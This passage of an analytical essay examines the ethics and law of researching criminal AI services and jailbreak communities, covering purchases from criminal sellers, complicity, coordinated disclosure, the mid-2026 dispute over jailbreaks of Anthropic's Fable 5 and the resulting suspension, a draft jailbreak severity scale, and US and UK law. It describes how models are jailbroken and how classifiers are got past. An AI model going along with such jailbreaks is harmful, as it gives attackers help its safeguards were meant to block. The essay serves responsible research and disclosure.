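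The excuse works better when a seller has limited stock. If a merchant has 1,000 accounts and a spammer is ready to buy them all, a researcher who buys them first keeps them from the spammer. But the Twitter merchants were selling working accounts again within two weeks of losing nearly all their accounts, so their stock was hardly limited. Hired hackers spent time on each decoy, sending about ten emails over up to 25 days, but the three services that Google tracked went after only about 13 accounts a week between them and could probably have fitted in a decoy without dropping another target.

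The researcher may mean that the seller would have stayed in business anyway, which is probably true of most single purchases. But every other customer could say the same, and together they provide all of the seller's income. One purchase is very unlikely to keep a seller in business, but if it does, all the other customers keep their access too.

### An example: $200 spent in two ways

Suppose a researcher has $200 to spend on criminal AI services. They could buy a month's subscription from a large seller whose 500 customers, including the researcher, each pay $200. Or they could spend $20 with each of ten small sellers that have 50 customers apiece.

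We assume that seven in ten sellers deliver a working product, as they did for Lin and colleagues. We also assume that each seller needs a minimum number of customers to stay open, and that this minimum is equally likely to be any number from one to the seller's current number of customers.

The chance that the large seller needs all 500 customers to stay open is then 1 in 500. If it does, the researcher's subscription keeps it open for 499 other people. Multiplying the two gives 499/500, so on average the purchase keeps about one other customer supplied. For a small seller the figure is 49/50, which is also about one, but the researcher is now paying ten small sellers, so the purchases together keep about ten other customers supplied.

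| | One large seller | Ten small sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Total paid | $200 | $200 |
| Researcher's share of each seller's income | 0.2% | 2% |
| Working products expected | 0.7 | 7 |
| Other customers kept supplied, on average | 1.0 | 9.8 |

On these assumptions, the number of sellers matters more than the amount spent. Ten small purchases from different sellers support about ten times as many criminal customers as one large purchase, but they also yield ten times as many products to study. Either way, the researcher supports about 1.4 criminal customers for each working product obtained. Researchers therefore have a reason to spread the money only if they need to compare services.

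The result depends heavily on how many customers a seller is assumed to need to stay open. If the large seller could manage with 300, the researcher's subscription doesn't affect whether it survives. If the small sellers are barely surviving, $20 could matter a great deal, so a researcher should avoid paying a seller who seems about to give up. Customers of a service that closes may also move to another, which would lower both figures.

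The calculations leave out what the customers do and whether anyone acts on the research. One customer might write phishing emails that nobody believes, while another might empty a pensioner's bank account. The calculations also cannot settle whether it is wrong to pay a criminal even when the payment changes nothing. A fraud victim might reasonably object to a university having paid the person who supplied the fraudster, however likely or unlikely it is that the money made a difference.

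### Conditions for a defensible purchase

Taken together, the studies suggest five conditions.

1. The research question needs a purchase. Researchers should first try public code, free tiers, other buyers' complaints and existing collections of data. The Twitter study passes this test easily, because the team could learn each merchant's habits only from accounts that it knew the merchant had sold.

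2. The researcher spends as little as possible. That means asking for a free copy, as Lin and colleagues did, and otherwise buying the shortest subscription that will answer the question. It also means setting a limit in advance and not paying a suspected fraud twice. Mirian and colleagues paid one hacking service in advance, paid again when it asked for more, and never saw it attempt a login. Researchers should publish the total, including what they lost to frauds.

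3. Any target belongs to the researcher, and the company whose systems the attack will touch has agreed. The hackers whom Mirian and colleagues hired also offered to break into Yahoo and Facebook accounts, but the researchers kept to Gmail, where they had permission. Someone testing a criminal chatbot should likewise keep its malware on an isolated machine and send its phishing emails to nobody who has not agreed to take part.

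4. Nobody resells or reuses what the researcher bought. Promising not to pass it on is not enough if the seller still has a copy, as the 7,000 resold Twitter accounts show. The researcher could ask the platform to lock such accounts as soon as the study no longer needs them.

5. The researcher reports the findings to those affected. For Kriminal that would include xAI, whose terms forbid reselling Grok's answers, according to SiliconANGLE. For the hacking services it should include the owners of the 372 accounts as well as Google. Twitter and Google had agreed to help before the researchers spent anything, and both used the results. Lin and colleagues reported theirs afterwards, and FlowGPT never answered. Researchers should therefore find out before they pay whether anyone is prepared to act on what they learn.

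## Contributing, withholding and disclosing techniques

A researcher who contributes to a community gives every member something to use and can't take it back, whereas one who buys from a criminal pays a single seller. Contributing includes posting a technique, improving somebody else's, confirming that one works, and doing favours to earn trust, such as fixing a member's script. Posting a new jailbreak is an obvious contribution, but a researcher may not think of confirming an old one that way because it takes only a few words.

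### Causing harm, enabling it and being complicit

People cause harm when they do it themselves, for example by releasing ransomware they got a model to write. They enable harm when they make it easier for someone else to cause it. They are complicit when they contribute to someone else's wrongdoing and know, or should know, what they are contributing to. The legal test, aiding and abetting, is separate and may lead to a different conclusion.

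A person can enable harm without being complicit in it. A computer security lecturer may have made a former student's thefts possible, but she is not complicit if she had no particular reason to suspect him. Someone who keeps watch during a burglary is complicit even if nobody interrupts it and his help makes no difference. "They would have managed without me" may therefore show that a person enabled nothing, but it does not clear them of complicity.

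A researcher who replies "this still works" under an old jailbreak on a Discord server gives members useful information, even though she didn't invent the prompt and they could all already read it. Prompts soon stop working, as Shen and colleagues found, and members who have plenty of old ones often don't know which still work.

If a member has 20 old prompts, only one of which works, and tries them in random order, he will need 10.5 attempts on average to find it, and each failure gives the developer a chance to notice him. If a researcher tells him which one works, he needs only one attempt, so she has at least slightly enabled whatever he does next.

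Whether she is complicit depends on what she knows about her readers. If they are hobbyists trying to make a chatbot swear, there is hardly any wrongdoing to be complicit in. If the person who posted above her in the thread has said he wants to write phishing emails, she knows what she is helping with. Most cases fall in between. On a server with thousands of members, she should expect a few to have bad intentions but can't tell which, so she has to consider what the prompt unlocks and what her reply is for.

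A reply that a researcher posts only to look like a regular is hard to defend, because she gains trust while people outside the server bear the risk. She could have tested the prompt, recorded the result and told the developer without replying. Replying "this doesn't work any more" doesn't avoid the problem, because it saves members time if it is true, and if it is false, she is lying to the people she is studying and spoiling her data.

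Improving a technique is usually worse than confirming that one works. The improvement creates a new attack, so the researcher cannot argue that members already had it.

### Why a jailbreak is hard to repair

A flaw in ordinary software is usually a mistake in particular lines of code, which the developer can correct with an update that protects everyone who installs it. A jailbroken model has no faulty line to correct. Its refusals come from training, and an attacker can word a request in countless ways. Developers can train the model to refuse more of these wordings, or add classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block any that look dangerous.

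Classifiers miss some attacks and block some harmless requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about a model it had released that June, explains that the company deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless. This "safety margin" stops more attacks but annoys people doing legitimate work. A classifier that Anthropic trained to stop one reported technique blocked it in over 99% of cases but also flagged more routine coding and debugging.

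A persistent attacker can still get past a defense that blocks 99% of attempts. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of getting through at least once. Real attackers should do worse because repeated attempts are easier to spot, and Anthropic says that what gets through is not detailed enough to help them. Still, a software developer would not normally consider a flaw fixed if one in a hundred attempts to exploit it succeeded.

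Safeguards have improved but are still unreliable. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on GPT-5-generation models, Xander Davies reported that his team had jailbroken every leading model it tested, though with increasing effort. More capable models were not much harder to break, as capability test scores explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Davies credited the improvement to developers' investment in safeguards.

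0DIN, which runs a bounty programme for flaws in AI models, tried its catalogue of known jailbreaks on three Anthropic models. It found 130 that worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. 0DIN lost access to Fable 5 partway through testing, so 11 is a minimum. Developers can evidently block most known jailbreaks, but some still work on models released long after the jailbreaks became known.

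An AI developer that runs a model on its own servers can protect every user at once, without waiting for anyone to install an update, but it can't do this for a model it has released for download. Google has defended its lack of a disclosure programme for jailbreaks by arguing that repairs need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) dispute this because some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

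### Open sharing and coordinated disclosure

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher first tells the affected developer about a flaw, and the two agree on when to make it public. People who favour open sharing would publish without waiting, partly because they think developers are slow to act on private reports. Mysk's *Thoughts on Responsible Disclosure* (2026) makes this case for ordinary software. Mysk had found leaks in Apple's browser engine that undermined Mysk's own privacy browser, Psylo, and was not willing to wait months for a fix. Other researchers had warned Apple in June 2025 that its Hide My Email feature could expose the address it was supposed to hide, and Apple took about 13 months to deal with the problem.

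AI developers can be even harder to reach. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak, which works for a wide range of harmful requests. He included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws.

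OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programmes for jailbreaks that could help someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement forbids them to reveal a jailbreak without the company's consent, even after the jailbreak is fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that participants may not be free to warn another developer whose model has the same weakness.

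Supporters of open sharing also want users and governments to know how weak the safeguards are. If all reports are private, the public has to rely on the assessment of the developer, who has an interest in making the safeguards look strong.

They also argue that secrecy keeps little from attackers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite research by one of them that combined simple, public techniques to find tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of the four leading models tested. Pliny the Liberator, a well-known pseudonymous jailbreaker, took part in Anthropic's jailbreak challenge and then called for the release of the data it collected. According to Web Directions' *Jailbreaking AGI*, a summary of a 2025 podcast, he wanted the wider community to work together on AI security.

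Critics reply that a working jailbreak is much more useful than knowing that jailbreaks exist. Anyone can paste a published prompt, including people who could never have written it. Hughes and colleagues found in 2026 that beginners in cybercrime do best with ready-made scripts, and beginners would probably use ready-made prompts too. A prompt can also spread in minutes, long before the developer has trained a classifier to stop it.

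The claim that attackers already have a technique is usually true of only some attackers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking to design explosives and plan attacks. Those members may not need a researcher's help, but many other people would. If someone had published the slow-spreading "Anarchy" prompts on the day they first appeared on Discord, the developers would have learned of them months earlier, but so would everyone else.

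The arguments for open sharing are good, but they mostly support publishing less than a working prompt. A researcher can put pressure on a developer by announcing that its model has a universal jailbreak and that the developer has ignored the report since October. Users also learn what they need to know from that announcement. They can't check the claim themselves, but an independent expert could check it for them.

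Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose something close to this. Their agreements would cover harmful answers and full prompts, but researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a deadline, and could tell governments and other affected developers before then. Eventually, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to receive reports, grade them and notify every affected developer at once. The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work for software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI flaws into CERT's process, but developers still have to choose to cooperate.

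Disclosure deadlines work less well for jailbreaks than for software flaws. Publishing the details of a software flaw does little damage once most people have installed the fix, but a jailbreak may still work, at least occasionally, when its deadline passes. At that point the researcher should be free to say that the problem exists and how the developer responded, but the passing of the deadline is a poor reason to release the prompt.

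### Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released two versions of its newest model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few trusted organisations could use it, for defensive security work.

Shortly after the release, Pliny announced on X that he had "liberated" Fable 5. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that he posted screenshots of answers on topics including cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic denied that this was a jailbreak. It said some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and the others contained only general information that was already public. It also said Pliny had persuaded the model to continue after it refused, but had not got past the separate classifiers that guard against the most dangerous uses. But the security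 expert Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that the restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days".

They were partly arguing about what the word "jailbreak" means. A model's refusals are a safeguard too, so getting past them is a jailbreak in the usual sense, even if the answers would be useless to a criminal. By the end of June, Anthropic was itself calling the jailbreaks reported so far "minor", meaning that they unlocked only requests in its safety margin. It is harder to judge whether Pliny obtained anything dangerous, because Anthropic was assessing its own product and screenshots are weak evidence.

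By Anthropic's account, the US government acted on a different finding. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model, as Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune. The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

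0DIN instead blames the order on the attention Pliny's post attracted. Anthropic is better placed to know, since it reviewed the Amazon report with the government.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published that evening, Anthropic complained that the government's letter had not given specific details of its concern. The company objected to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over one narrow jailbreak, and argued that applying the same standard to all developers "would essentially halt all new model deployments".

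Anthropic then tested how much the technique had exposed. Three less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, even Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. This is good evidence that the answers in the report were of little use to attackers, but weaker evidence about the technique itself, because the researchers might have got more from Fable 5 by giving it harder problems. Anthropic wrote that the technique had exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart, but the comparison with weaker models could not establish that by itself.

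The government said much less about its reasons. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on X that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. During the ban, the programmer Simon Willison quoted a news report in which an anonymous source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that the dispute might stem mainly from Anthropic's attitude and officials feeling dismissed.

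A better defence of the order is that officials were dealing with a model that was unusually good at hacking, and had no agreed way to tell a trivial jailbreak from a serious one. Unlike a suspension, a wave of cyberattacks could not be reversed. That might justify a pause of a few days, but it is a less convincing reason for 18 days, because Anthropic had reported on the first evening that other public models could find the same flaws.

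Anthropic trained its new classifier during the suspension. It says government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. On 30 June Lutnick wrote to the company that a licence was "no longer required", according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned the next day.

In July Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which in some cases approached Mythos 5 in hacking ability. The blogger TheZvi's post *Claude Opus 5* quotes the company's decision to let all users look for vulnerabilities in source code, because finding bugs is a normal part of writing secure software. Anthropic thus soon openly offered much the same kind of help that the Amazon researchers had needed a jailbreak to get. This fits Anthropic's claim that the researchers had found nothing dangerous, although the company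 was again judging its own product.

Pliny's public post seems to have had less effect than an unpublished report. Red-teamers therefore cannot assume that a private report will have little effect. Before sending one, they should try the same request on weaker models and include the results, so that readers can see how much the jailbreak adds.

### Scoring a jailbreak

After the suspension Anthropic published a draft scale for rating such findings, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four criteria and adds up the scores:

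- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, with the top score of 4 for work at the level of an expert in the field, or help that greatly speeds up such experts, where misuse would have severe consequences.
- Breadth: how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
- Ease of weaponisation: how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack, once they have it.
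- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

The total gives a minimum level, which assessors may raise if, for example, the developer has no quick way to block the technique. If the capability gain is zero, they stop scoring and rate the jailbreak CJS-0.

Capability gain depends on the date of the assessment. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw that month would have been serious, but it would score zero today because every security scanner can detect the flaw.

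If Anthropic's tests were right, the Amazon finding would probably score zero too. That would be awkward, because Anthropic wrote the scale and lost 18 days over the finding. The principle is still reasonable, since attackers gain little from a jailbreak if they can get the same help elsewhere. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome the draft, but they want researchers to be able to appeal to an independent expert when a developer grades its own model, because developers benefit from low scores.

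We can also use the scale to see how posting a technique changes its score. Suppose a researcher invents a jailbreak that gets a model to do nearly expert work on several kinds of attack. Someone who is good with language models can make it work in a few tries. She tells only the developer, but a colleague then posts it to a server with 50,000 members. We assume that all four criteria run from 0 to 4, as capability gain does.

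| | Known only to the researcher and developer | Just posted | A week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Breadth | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ease of weaponisation | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Discoverability | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 7 | 11 | 12 |

Posting a jailbreak raises its discoverability score by four points, from the minimum to the maximum, and at first changes no other score. Ease of weaponisation already assumes that the attacker has the technique, so it rises only if members rewrite the prompt to work more reliably. Capability gain would fall if other public tools caught up. Breadth stays the same unless members find new uses, in which case the original score was too low. If the four extra points raise the jailbreak by even one severity level, posting has made it several times more serious.

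According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the draft has a middle step on discoverability for techniques that ordinary red-teaming would find. Posting a jailbreak that started at that step would add fewer points. This gives some weight to the argument that attackers already have a technique, but anyone making that argument should be able to say how they know.

Replying "This still works" would not change any of the scores, because the jailbreak was already on the server, but it could save a member nine or ten attempts. The scale rates jailbreaks rather than people's conduct, so an unchanged score does not show that a contribution was harmless.

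### Withholding a technique

Keeping a jailbreak secret protects people only until somebody else finds it, so a researcher who withholds one from the public should still tell the developer if it could do serious harm. Reporting became easier for Fable 5 after the suspension, when Anthropic opened a channel for cyber jailbreaks. Anyone can submit one without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected developers. Anthropic does not pay for these submissions, but researchers now have little excuse for posting such a jailbreak to a server first. Those with other kinds of jailbreak, or with jailbreaks of other companies' models, may have to find a sympathetic employee. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have often had to rely on personal contacts.

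Researchers can publish the result of a jailbreak test while withholding the method. The UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before its release and found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks, often within hours. OpenAI disclosed this in the document it published with the model in July 2026. Customers and governments could use the disclosure to judge how far to trust the safeguards without seeing a working prompt.

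Members may have asked everyone to keep the techniques they share private, as some did on the Discord servers that Shen and colleagues studied. A researcher who reports one to the developer may deprive those members of a jailbreak they value. But she can report it without saying who wrote it or where she saw it, and protecting people it might harm matters more than letting others keep using it. If she interviews members, she should tell them beforehand that she will report dangerous techniques, so that they can decide what to show her. She has no duty to report a trick that only makes a chatbot swear, and if its author wants it kept private, she may as well agree.

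## When taking part breaks the law

Some legal conduct can still make a researcher complicit in a crime, and some illegal conduct harms no one. The most detailed official account of where criminal liability begins is the US Department of Justice's *Legal Considerations when Gathering Online Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2020). The department's Cybersecurity Unit wrote it for security companies whose staff visit forums where people plan computer crimes and sell stolen data. It covers reading, asking questions, exchanging information, buying stolen data, and buying malware or details of security flaws.

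The guidance has no legal force and covers only federal criminal law, leaving out civil liability, state law and the law of other countries. A researcher who follows it can therefore still face charges or a lawsuit. A purchase, for example, may break state laws on receiving stolen property, according to the law firm WilmerHale's summary, *Justice Department Issues Guidance on Online Intelligence Gathering for Cybersecurity*. The department also assumes its readers have no criminal purpose, and the guidance excludes forums that trade in drugs or child abuse images.

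Version 1.0, from February 2020, appears to be the only version. The Department of Justice's *Cybersecurity Unit* page lists the guidance but no successor. The guidance predates ChatGPT and does not mention jailbreaks. It also predates the department's May 2022 policy on good-faith research. That policy gave researchers some comfort but left grey areas, according to Mondaq's *New DOJ CFAA enforcement policy offers solace*.

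| Activity | Risk of federal prosecution | Main laws | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Practically none | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, Wiretap Act | Using a stolen login, breaking in or intercepting messages |
| Asking questions | Marginal for general questions | State solicitation laws, aiding and abetting, conspiracy | Appearing to ask for a crime |
| Exchanging information | Serious if members can use it for crime | Aiding and abetting, conspiracy | Knowing what a member plans, or agreeing to it |
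| Buying stolen data | Low for one's own data, higher for other people's | Access device fraud, theft of trade secrets, sanctions and terrorism laws | Who owns the data, what kind it is and who is selling it |
| Buying flaws or malware | Generally low without criminal intent | Wiretap Act, sanctions and terrorism laws | Malware that intercepts messages, or a prohibited seller |

### Getting in and reading

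The Department of Justice sees "practically no risk of federal criminal liability" in reading and collecting openly posted messages without communicating with anyone. Sundriyal and colleagues' study of Dread closely fits that description. The legal risk comes mainly from how a researcher gains access to a forum.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal hacking law, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. A forum's operators can authorise access even if they are criminals, so the safest way in is to use a login they have issued. Someone who uses a member's stolen password may violate both the CFAA and the law on fraud involving access devices, such as passwords and card numbers. Breaking into the forum's server may also be a crime, even if the forum itself is criminal. If the intruder installs a program that secretly copies members' messages in transit,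 the Wiretap Act may apply as well. Taking screenshots of pages the account is allowed to see avoids these problems.

The law is less clear when a researcher has a valid account but breaks the forum's rules. The department warned in 2020 that this might make the access unlawful, and cited conflicting court opinions. The following year the Supreme Court narrowed the CFAA in Van Buren v. United States, holding that a police officer who was entitled to search a database did not violate the Act by doing so for an improper reason. The ruling makes the warning less worrying, but the court left open whether written rules alone can make access unauthorised.

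Using an invented identity is usually lawful if the researcher does not commit fraud or another crime with it. Pretending to be a real person is riskier. Pretending to be a federal official is a crime, and Washington State lets people sue those who impersonate them online.

### Asking questions

Solicitation means asking someone to commit a crime. According to the Department of Justice, few federal solicitation laws could apply to computer crime, but many states have broader ones. If somebody acts on the request, the person who made it may also face federal charges of aiding and abetting or conspiracy.

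A researcher who asks how sellers price stolen passwords is asking for information, but if she asks whether anybody can get into a particular company's network, she appears to be trying to hire someone to do it. Even if she only wants to know whether such services exist, a member could take the question as a request and break in.

The chatbot that Bossi and colleagues used asked a man about a stolen database he already held. That is closer to the first kind of question, since he had already committed the theft. A question he could answer only by logging in to the victim's system again would be much more dangerous. Researchers who let a chatbot choose its own words should block such questions before the chatbot starts talking to people.

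Permission can also change the legal position. Mirian and colleagues made requests of their hired hackers that sound like clear solicitation, but the targets were the researchers' own decoys and Google had agreed.

### Exchanging information

Aiding and abetting means helping someone else commit a crime, and federal law punishes the helper as if they had committed it themselves. Under the test the Department of Justice takes from Rosemond v. United States, a 2014 Supreme Court case, the helper must do something that furthers the crime, intending to make it easier to commit. The act itself can be lawful. A person who actively takes part while fully aware of the circumstances has the necessary intent, even if they dislike some of what the others are doing.

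The department gives the example of a practitioner who advises forum members on malware, knowing that the advice will help them break into a network. If the members then break in, the practitioner may be guilty, even without intending to help with that particular crime.

The same could apply to a researcher who tells a would-be phisher that an old jailbreak still works, if the phisher then uses it to defraud people. As with moral complicity, much depends on what the researcher knows about her readers, but a prosecutor also has to prove every element of a particular crime.

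Conspiracy is an agreement between two or more people to commit a crime, even if the crime never happens. Under the general federal conspiracy law, at least one member must also do something to advance the plan. That act can be lawful, and the defendant need not be the one who does it. The CFAA has its own conspiracy provision, which the department reads as requiring only the agreement.

Someone who only pretends to agree to a crime is not a conspirator. For example, a member might propose robbing a hospital's payroll system and ask a researcher's persona to build a fake login page. She might answer "I'm in" so she can find out which hospital it is and warn it. If she never meant to take part and never builds the page, she has not joined a conspiracy or supplied the help he asked for. But her message looks exactly like one from a real accomplice, so police who seize the chat log can't tell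 from it what she intended.

### Why intent protects a reader better than a contributor

For most serious crimes, prosecutors have to prove both an act and a state of mind. Someone who only reads public posts has done nothing to help a criminal, so investigators have little to charge her with even if they doubt her motives.

A researcher who contributes code has already carried out the act that the offence requires, so her defence depends on what she knew and intended. Her research purpose explains why she joined, but it doesn't show that she was unaware of what a member would do with her code. If she contributed to earn trust, as researchers usually do, her defence is weaker still. She earns that trust by giving help that works, so she can hardly claim that she didn't expect anyone to find it useful.

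The Department of Justice advises practitioners not to provide "any true, accurate, or useful information" that could advance a crime. A researcher who follows this advice cannot join some criminal forums, which admit newcomers only after they have supplied malware or stolen data, or proved that they have committed a crime.

### Buying stolen data and malware

The Department of Justice says federal prosecutors have not typically charged people who merely tried to buy back their own stolen data. A security company buying on behalf of the owner is in much the same position. But the seller may deliver a file that also contains records stolen from other victims. The buyer should then set those records aside, stop reading them, and promptly contact the police or the records' owners. It should not offer to return them for a contract or anything else of value, because the owners might see that as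 extortion.

Knowingly buying other people's data is riskier. Many federal laws on stolen passwords and account numbers apply only if the buyer intends fraud or another crime, which protects an honest researcher. Trade secrets need more care because buying one can be a crime if the buyer knows it is stolen, intends it to benefit someone other than its owner, and knows or intends that this will hurt the owner. The owner can also sue, even if prosecutors don't bring charges. These distinctions help a company that has lost its customer records more than an academic who wants to study them, since the academic rarely owns the data or has the owner's permission.

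Buying malware or details of a security flaw is generally legal for someone with no criminal intent, but the department makes two exceptions. The first comes from the Wiretap Act, which forbids people to possess a device if they know, or have reason to know, that its design makes it "primarily useful" for secretly intercepting communications. Software can count as such a device. In 2016 a federal appeals court allowed a claim under this law to proceed against the maker of a program that a man had used to capture his wife's messages.

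This exception matters to researchers because possession can itself be the offence. Spyware that secretly forwards a victim's messages may count as an interception device, but a program that only disguises other malware probably would not. A subscription to a criminal chatbot is not obviously an interception device either, though the chatbot might write one. The department advises coordinating with law enforcement before buying anything that might fall under the law.

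The second exception depends on the seller. It is a crime to give material support, which can include money, to an organisation the US has designated as a foreign terrorist group. The buyer must know about the organisation's designation or its terrorism, but need not want to help with terrorism. So a researcher who knowingly bought stolen data from a member of such a group could be guilty even if her only aim was to return it to its owner.

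### Sanctions and the anonymous seller

US sanctions, mainly under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, forbid dealings with people and organisations that the government has listed, including some it accuses of cyberattacks. A buyer who breaks these rules commits a crime only if they do so wilfully. The Department of Justice acknowledges that wilfulness would be hard to prove against someone who bought from a seller they knew only by a username.

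The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), however, can impose civil fines under strict liability, so a buyer can be liable without knowing who the seller was. For example, the Treasury sanctioned Evil Corp, a Russian group behind malware that stole bank logins, in December 2019. A US researcher who bought a sample from an anonymous seller and later learned that he belonged to the group could in principle owe a fine, even if she had no way of finding out beforehand.

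The maximum penalty far exceeds what researchers usually spend. In 2025 it was about $378,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. OFAC may impose much less, or nothing, depending on the circumstances. The department suggests searching OFAC's list of sanctioned people before doing business with anyone, and having a written compliance programme, which may reduce a penalty.

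A researcher can search the list for the forum's name, the seller's usernames and any cryptocurrency address, and keep a copy of the results. Finding nothing proves little, since criminals change names easily. The same check applies to entry fees, since somebody receives the money even when the researcher deals with no seller.

### Preparing for an investigation

Police watching a criminal forum may be unable to tell a researcher from a criminal, especially if she has worked hard to seem like one. Research outside forums can also attract suspicion. Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill* reports that police came to the door of Simon Whittaker, a security consultant in Belfast, after wrongly connecting his research with WannaCry, the 2017 ransomware outbreak.

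The Department of Justice advises organisations to prepare written "rules of engagement" and have their lawyers check them. The rules should cover how staff may enter forums, what personas they may use, and what they should do if somebody asks them to take part in a crime. A researcher who has been talking to a forum member for weeks may be tempted to agree when he asks for a small favour. Refusing is easier if she and her employer have already decided that she must.

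Staff should also keep records of their plans, their activity on the forum and how they used what they learned. These could help show that they were working for their employer and not committing crimes on the side. Records made at the time are much more convincing than an explanation after an arrest, since a criminal could also claim to have been doing research. But detailed logs may identify people who were promised anonymity, and a court may order staff to hand over the logs. Staff should therefore record their own actions fully but collect no more about forum members than the study needs.

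The department also recommends getting to know the local office of the FBI or the Secret Service before starting. Agents who know about a project are less likely to mistake it for a crime, and can warn researchers who are about to disrupt an investigation. Having this contact doesn't give the researcher immunity. She also needs to consider what it would mean for members, some of whom would talk to a university researcher but not to one in regular contact with the FBI.

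The department also advises reporting ongoing or impending computer crimes promptly. That makes sense for a security company, but it conflicts with the promises of confidentiality that some interviewers make, including one in the study by Hutchings and Holt. Researchers who intend to follow this advice should tell participants so before they agree to talk.

An independent red-teamer has no legal department and no employer to confirm what she was doing. She can still write down her rules, ask a lawyer to review them and keep dated notes. These records won't carry as much weight as a company's, but they are better than having none.

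### Treaties on attack tools

Some countries have made it a crime to make or share hacking tools for criminal use, whether or not anyone uses them. Many of these laws reflect Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, a 2001 Council of Europe treaty on cybercrime. The article requires member countries to outlaw making, selling, obtaining or distributing programs designed or adapted primarily for hacking offences, as well as stolen passwords, when the person intends someone to use them for such an offence. Countries may opt out of much of the article, but they must still ban the sale and distribution of passwords and access codes.

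Article 6 excludes tools that people make or share for purposes other than crime, "such as for the authorised testing or protection of a computer system". This clearly protects a tester whose client has given permission. An independent researcher can also argue that she has no criminal purpose, but the example does not describe her because nobody has authorised her tests.

Article 11 of the UN Convention against Cybercrime covers much the same tools and contains a similar exclusion. The General Assembly adopted the convention in December 2024, and countries began signing it in Hanoi in October 2025. It takes effect 90 days after the fortieth country joins. Neither treaty directly makes anyone a criminal, so a researcher's legal risk depends on how her own country has written the offence into law.

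### The United Kingdom

Section 3A of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, the UK's main cybercrime law, contains three offences, each with a maximum sentence of two years. The first is making or supplying an "article", which can be a program or data, intending that someone will use it for a computer misuse offence. The second is obtaining an article for that purpose. The third is supplying one while believing that someone is likely to use it for such an offence, even if the supplier does not want to help.

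This last offence is a serious problem for anyone who contributes to a criminal forum. Suppose a researcher posts working code for breaking into a common type of server to gain members' trust. She hopes nobody will use it but believes somebody probably will. US prosecutors would have to connect her to a crime and show that she intended to help with it, but under section 3A her belief could be enough. Posting the code on a site for security professionals would be easier to defend, since she would have less reason to expect misuse.

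A jailbreak prompt is also data, but section 3A would cover it only if the expected use was a computer misuse offence, such as breaking into a system. If members want to write fraudulent emails, the Fraud Act 2006 is more relevant, as it has its own offence of supplying articles for use in fraud.

The government has promised a defence for researchers, but it would help very few of them. In May 2026 it announced that reform of the Act would form part of a National Security Bill. Sources briefed on the plans told The Record that the defence would cover only scanning internet-connected systems (*UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*). Researchers would have to stop as soon as they found a flaw, so they could not check that it was real. They would also have to be British, do the work themselves and have an accreditation held by only about 300 of the nearly 70,000 people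 in the industry.

Even those 300 would get no protection for sharing a tool on a forum. When asked in February whether the defence would cover threat intelligence, which includes studying criminals' plans, the security minister pointed to a continuing review, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cybersecurity* (2026). The government fears that a broad defence would give criminals legal cover. That concern is reasonable when people break into systems and then call it research, but it does not explain why nationality should matter.

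For now, British researchers have to rely on prosecutors' judgement. One researcher told a senior police officer about entering a criminal's network during an investigation. The Record reports that the officer said not to worry, because prosecutors would consider the public interest. He may well have been right, but a researcher can't show a conversation like that to an insurer or an employer.

### Germany

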